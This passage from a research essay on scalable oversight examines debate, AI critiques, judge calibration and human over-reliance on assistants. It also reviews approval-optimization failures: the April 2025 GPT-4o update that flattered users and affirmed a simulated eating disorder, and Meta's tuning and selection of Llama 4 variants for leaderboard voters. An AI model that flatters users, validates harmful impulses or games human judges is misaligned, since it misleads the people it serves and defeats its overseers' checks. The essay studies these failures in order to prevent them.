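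Khan and colleagues warn that their results depend on verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not detect this. The warning applies strongly to z, because a debater can quote the known data to support a tested claim but has nothing comparable to quote for a claim the data never tested.

### Critiques, explanations and over-reliance

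In amplification, assistants help the judge directly instead of arguing for a side. One danger is that people accept an assistant's conclusion without checking it.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested how an AI assistant affected people's fact-checking of AI-written text. The assistant made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. The researchers also combined human and AI ratings according to how confident the AI was, which gave better results than either kind alone.

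*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines over-reliance on the hardest questions, using 122 from the low-confidence group, where a combined system most needs human judgment. The AI was right on 46 of them and wrong on 76. Its help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when it was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Seeing the AI's answers did not make people less accurate on average, but it also didn't reliably help them correct its mistakes.

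*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that combining people with AI works best when the two make different mistakes and there is some way to exploit the difference. This could be a problem for z because language models learn from human writing and may share many human misconceptions. An assistant that shares the labellers' mistake will confirm it and probably make them more confident in it.

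Critique falls between explanation and debate, since the critic looks for faults but no one has to take the other side. Elasky and colleagues cite studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics also reported flaws that did not exist. They also cite a finding that larger models are better critics but produce work that is harder to criticize. Whether critics keep up with a model that writes z could depend on which effect is stronger. Elasky and colleagues also summarize a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate succeeded most often at a given difference in ability, but all four methods succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

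The fact-checking results suggest that assistants helping labellers score z should show evidence before conclusions, and perhaps withhold their own ratings entirely. This is easiest when someone has already published something about the claim. When there is no direct evidence, an assistant can offer only reasoning or analogies, and people may find it hard to use these without also adopting the assistant's conclusion.

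### From choosing an answer to scoring a text

No judge in these debate experiments stated the probability of a long text. Most judges chose between two answers or decided whether one answer was correct. Michael and colleagues came closest to the plausibility score. They asked judges for the probability that each of two answers was correct, and rewarded them according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer.

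Judges look worse on this measure than on accuracy. Someone who always says 50 percent scores −1 bit per question. After human debates, judges averaged about −0.8 bits, excluding a small penalty for long sessions. A judge who was right 84 percent of the time and always said 84 percent would have averaged −0.63. After sessions with a single human adviser, 74 percent of verdicts were right, but judges scored slightly below −1, worse than if they had always said 50 percent, because they lost more on a few confident mistakes than they gained from all their correct verdicts.

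Rahman and colleagues found something similar with a different measure, the average squared error of people's stated probabilities. Always saying 50 percent gives an error of 0.25. The error was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after talking to a single adviser.

Overconfidence would reduce the penalty for adding claims to z. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges who were at least 95 percent sure were right 88 percent of the time. If people made the same mistake about z, and gave a claim a probability of 0.95 when it deserved 0.88, adding the claim would lower the text's log probability by about 0.05 nats instead of 0.13. With a thousand such independent claims, people would overrate the text by about 77 nats. Researchers could correct for the average error if they measured it on claims with known answers, but a search would still tend to select claims on which people were more overconfident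 than usual.

Decomposition is supposed to make each judgment easier by giving a judge only a small part of the task. In the human debates about stories, judges did well after seeing on average only 3.5 percent of each story, but this is a limited test of the idea. The debaters chose those passages to settle a single question. The plausibility of z depends on every claim in it and on how the claims fit together, so no small set of passages can settle it. The judges also read the entire debate, while in the original theory a judge might check only one small step at the end.

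Kenton and colleagues tried a simpler approach, asking Alice to divide her solutions into numbered steps of limited length. Her accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell quickly. They suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. The same judge still read all the steps, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a different judge checked each one.

The error rates in these experiments are also far too high for the theoretical guarantees to be useful. In the earlier example, an argument had three levels, and errors could grow fourfold at each level. Khan and colleagues' human judges were wrong 12 percent of the time after debate, which would put the limit on the final error rate above 100 percent. The limit would still be meaningless if the researchers kept only the judgments that people were at least 75 percent sure of, 6 percent of which were wrong.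 The smallest claims in a decomposed text might be much easier to judge than questions about a whole story, but a debater who wanted a false text to win would steer the judge towards the hardest ones.

A judge who corrects one claim also has to apply the correction to related claims, or the text's joint probability will still be wrong. Carro and colleagues tested this by having people read a debate about one statement and then answer a question about another statement on the same topic. Participants were right 58.4 percent of the time, about as often as when the question was about the debated statement, but the likely range ran from 49 to 67 percent, so the result is also consistent with guessing.

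## Deployed systems: tuning on user approval

AI companies already optimize their products on the judgments of far more people than any of these experiments involved. These deployments lack controlled conditions, and often only the company knows what it changed. But they can show whether optimizing for approval causes problems outside the laboratory, and whether a company's own tests would detect them.

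### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT's replies included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

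OpenAI trains these updates by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreement.

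The search for z also adds a measure of approval to another signal, so the relative weight of the two matters there too. If researchers assume gaps in probability twice as large as the real ones when they turn labellers' choices into scores, a false clause with a true advantage of 3 nats gets an advantage of 6. Cancelling that advantage in the earlier illustration would then take 12 known examples instead of 6.

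OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly raised sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and no release test measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

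The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem because it relied on the same kind of quick approval that the new signal rewarded. Neither such a test nor averaging more ratings can reveal a mistake that most people share. Asking new labellers whether the winning z is plausible would have the same weakness. The staff who had doubts had spent much longer with the model and knew OpenAI's written standards for its behaviour, so slow review by people like them may be more useful than a larger number of quick ratings.

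By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem with the model. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

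The quick recovery depended on users noticing the flattery in their own conversations. A false claim in z might go unnoticed until people had acted on a forecast and learned the outcome, which could take years.

So optimization for approval can go wrong in a product with hundreds of millions of users and still pass the developer's tests. The cause is less certain, because OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The laboratory studies of flattery make it plausible that the ratings contributed, but in those studies selection sometimes reduced flattery. OpenAI also did not say what share of replies were sycophantic.

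### A model tuned for voters

Chatbot Arena, which supplied the data for one of Wen and colleagues' learned judges, is also a public leaderboard for language models, run by an organization now called LMArena. Its visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. The leaderboard gives each model a strength, π, by assuming that:

probability that model A beats model B = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

Barnes would turn labellers' choices into plausibility scores in a similar way.

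When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard for an "experimental chat version" of its Llama 4 Maverick model, which ranked second. The standard version that Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labelled this one experimental.

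The fall of 30 places probably exaggerates the difference, because many models on the leaderboard have nearly equal scores. Meta also didn't explain how else the two versions differed, so the ranks don't show how much of the gap came from style. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that in January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His statement supports the charge that Meta chose versions to suit the tests, but it doesn't show why voters preferred this one.

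### Picking the best of 27

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had also tested 27 unreleased models on the leaderboard in the month before the launch. LMArena allowed such tests and published only the scores of models that companies went on to release. A company could therefore use best-of-n selection, with public votes as the score. The result is regressional Goodhart failure, because selecting the highest score also selects for luck in the votes.

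To see how much luck affected the scores, the researchers entered the same model twice without telling LMArena. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margin of error of about 20 points. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best result exploits luck of this size. The advantage in votes is small, since a 17-point lead on the leaderboard's scale, which works like chess ratings, means winning about 52 percent of contests.

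The two sides disagree about how much a company can gain by testing multiple versions of a model. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures from their simulation, about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of model strengths. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. Willison complained that an earlier reply from LMArena had ignored the main issue, that companies could hide their worse results. Both sides have a stake in the leaderboard, since LMArena runs it and several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on it.

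LMArena is right that new votes remove the effect of luck. Researchers could do the same for z by having new labellers score the winning text before anyone relies on its score. But a bias that most voters share, such as a liking for long answers, would remain no matter how many new votes were collected.

Singh and colleagues also tested what a company could gain by training on the leaderboard's data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data and compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the leaderboard. They also tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

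| Share of training data from the leaderboard | Contests won on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The gain on leaderboard questions did not carry over to general knowledge. LMArena objected that an AI model, not human voters, had judged the ArenaHard contests. The result is still relevant to z, since a search for z would also rely mostly on a learned judge. However, training on leaderboard questions may have truly improved the answers to them, and MMLU would not detect that.

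### Length, formatting and tone

A leaderboard can try to separate what an answer says from how it looks. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the leaderboard at the time, added style to the voting formula:

log odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (difference in style)

Fitting the strengths and γ together gives an estimate of how each model would do if both answers had the same style. LMSYS included length and three kinds of formatting. The coefficient for length was 0.249, and no formatting coefficient exceeded 0.031. If LMSYS scaled these features to a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56 percent of contests between otherwise equal models. With the correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

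The same correction lowered the experimental Llama 4 model only from second to fifth, still far above the standard version's 32nd place. The remaining gap could reflect better answers or unmeasured features that appeal to voters.

LMArena later added tone to its analysis in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Negative answers did so only 36 percent of the time, but very negative answers did so 54 percent of the time. One of LMArena's examples suggests a possible reason. A user asked when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the "very negative" answer said this had never happened and the question was nonsense. The harsh tone came from correcting the user, so adjusting for tone could also remove some credit for being right. LMSYS had the same concern about length, since a worked explanation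 can make an answer both longer and better.

Asking people to judge accuracy separately may not help much. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring each quality separately made AI judges noticeably better at assessing accuracy but did not significantly improve crowd workers' judgments. A learned judge can also pick up a bias from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, biased examples making up less than 1 percent of the data were enough to cause a significant preference for certain formats.

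A preference for length would be especially harmful in the search for z, where each added claim should lower the plausibility score. If labellers find longer texts more convincing, their bias counteracts this penalty. Researchers could correct the scores for length, as LMSYS did with votes, but they would first have to separate the bias from the penalty.

### Proofs that a computer can check

By comparison, a search for a mathematical proof can use an exact check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI, which Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, it is extremely hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. OpenAI released Lean versions of this proof and some of the others.

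Lean is a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving that code is correct (Computational Complexity, 2026). Hartnett explains in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that Lean lets people split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and combine the solutions with confidence. Debate and amplification are meant to do something similar for z, though the pieces of z are uncertain and interdependent.

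Lean can also check far more than anyone could read. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November 2026, Anthropic's models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days. A few days after that proof, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1970s conjecture about the limits of algebraic calculation (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

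These very powerful searches produced true results. In the earlier formula, E is zero for a proof checker that works correctly, so a harder search has no errors to exploit. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that models trained on true correctness misled people less, and it suggests that the harm comes from the judge's errors and not from search alone. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because proofs and chatbot answers differ in many other ways, and nobody has repeated these searches with human approval in place of Lean.

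Experts' reactions to the proofs suggest that human approval would have been a poor guide. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, called the paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help. She found many of the citations irrelevant and the central construction bizarre. Many of her colleagues had doubted that the conjecture was true. Another of the 372 results answered a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected. A search guided by experts' sense of plausibility might have rejected these true results, so errors in the plausibility score can keep surprising lessons out of z as well as let falsehoods in.

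Even with Lean, people have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose a theorem is about every number in a set, but a mistake in the definition leaves the set empty. Any claim about all its members is then true, and Lean will accept a proof from which mathematicians learn nothing. In a discussion on Hacker News, a commenter speaking for an AI proof system called Aristotle said that a Lean proof leaves no doubt if someone has formalized the statement correctly. Another commenter asked how anyone could verify that an AI had done so.

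This resembles the text that uses "diamond" to mean an image of a diamond, but it is easier to guard against. Mathematicians can concentrate on the statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually much shorter than the proof, but the meaning could change in any sentence of z that people later rely on.

There is also no equivalent of Lean for checking the plausibility of background claims, because no agreed set of rules determines how probable it is that a drug has a certain side effect or that an economy will recover within a year. The data term is the closest thing imitative generalization has to such a check. Neither the leaderboard nor, as far as OpenAI has said, the new ChatGPT signal had anything similar, so these cases don't show how well the data term would restrain a search for z.
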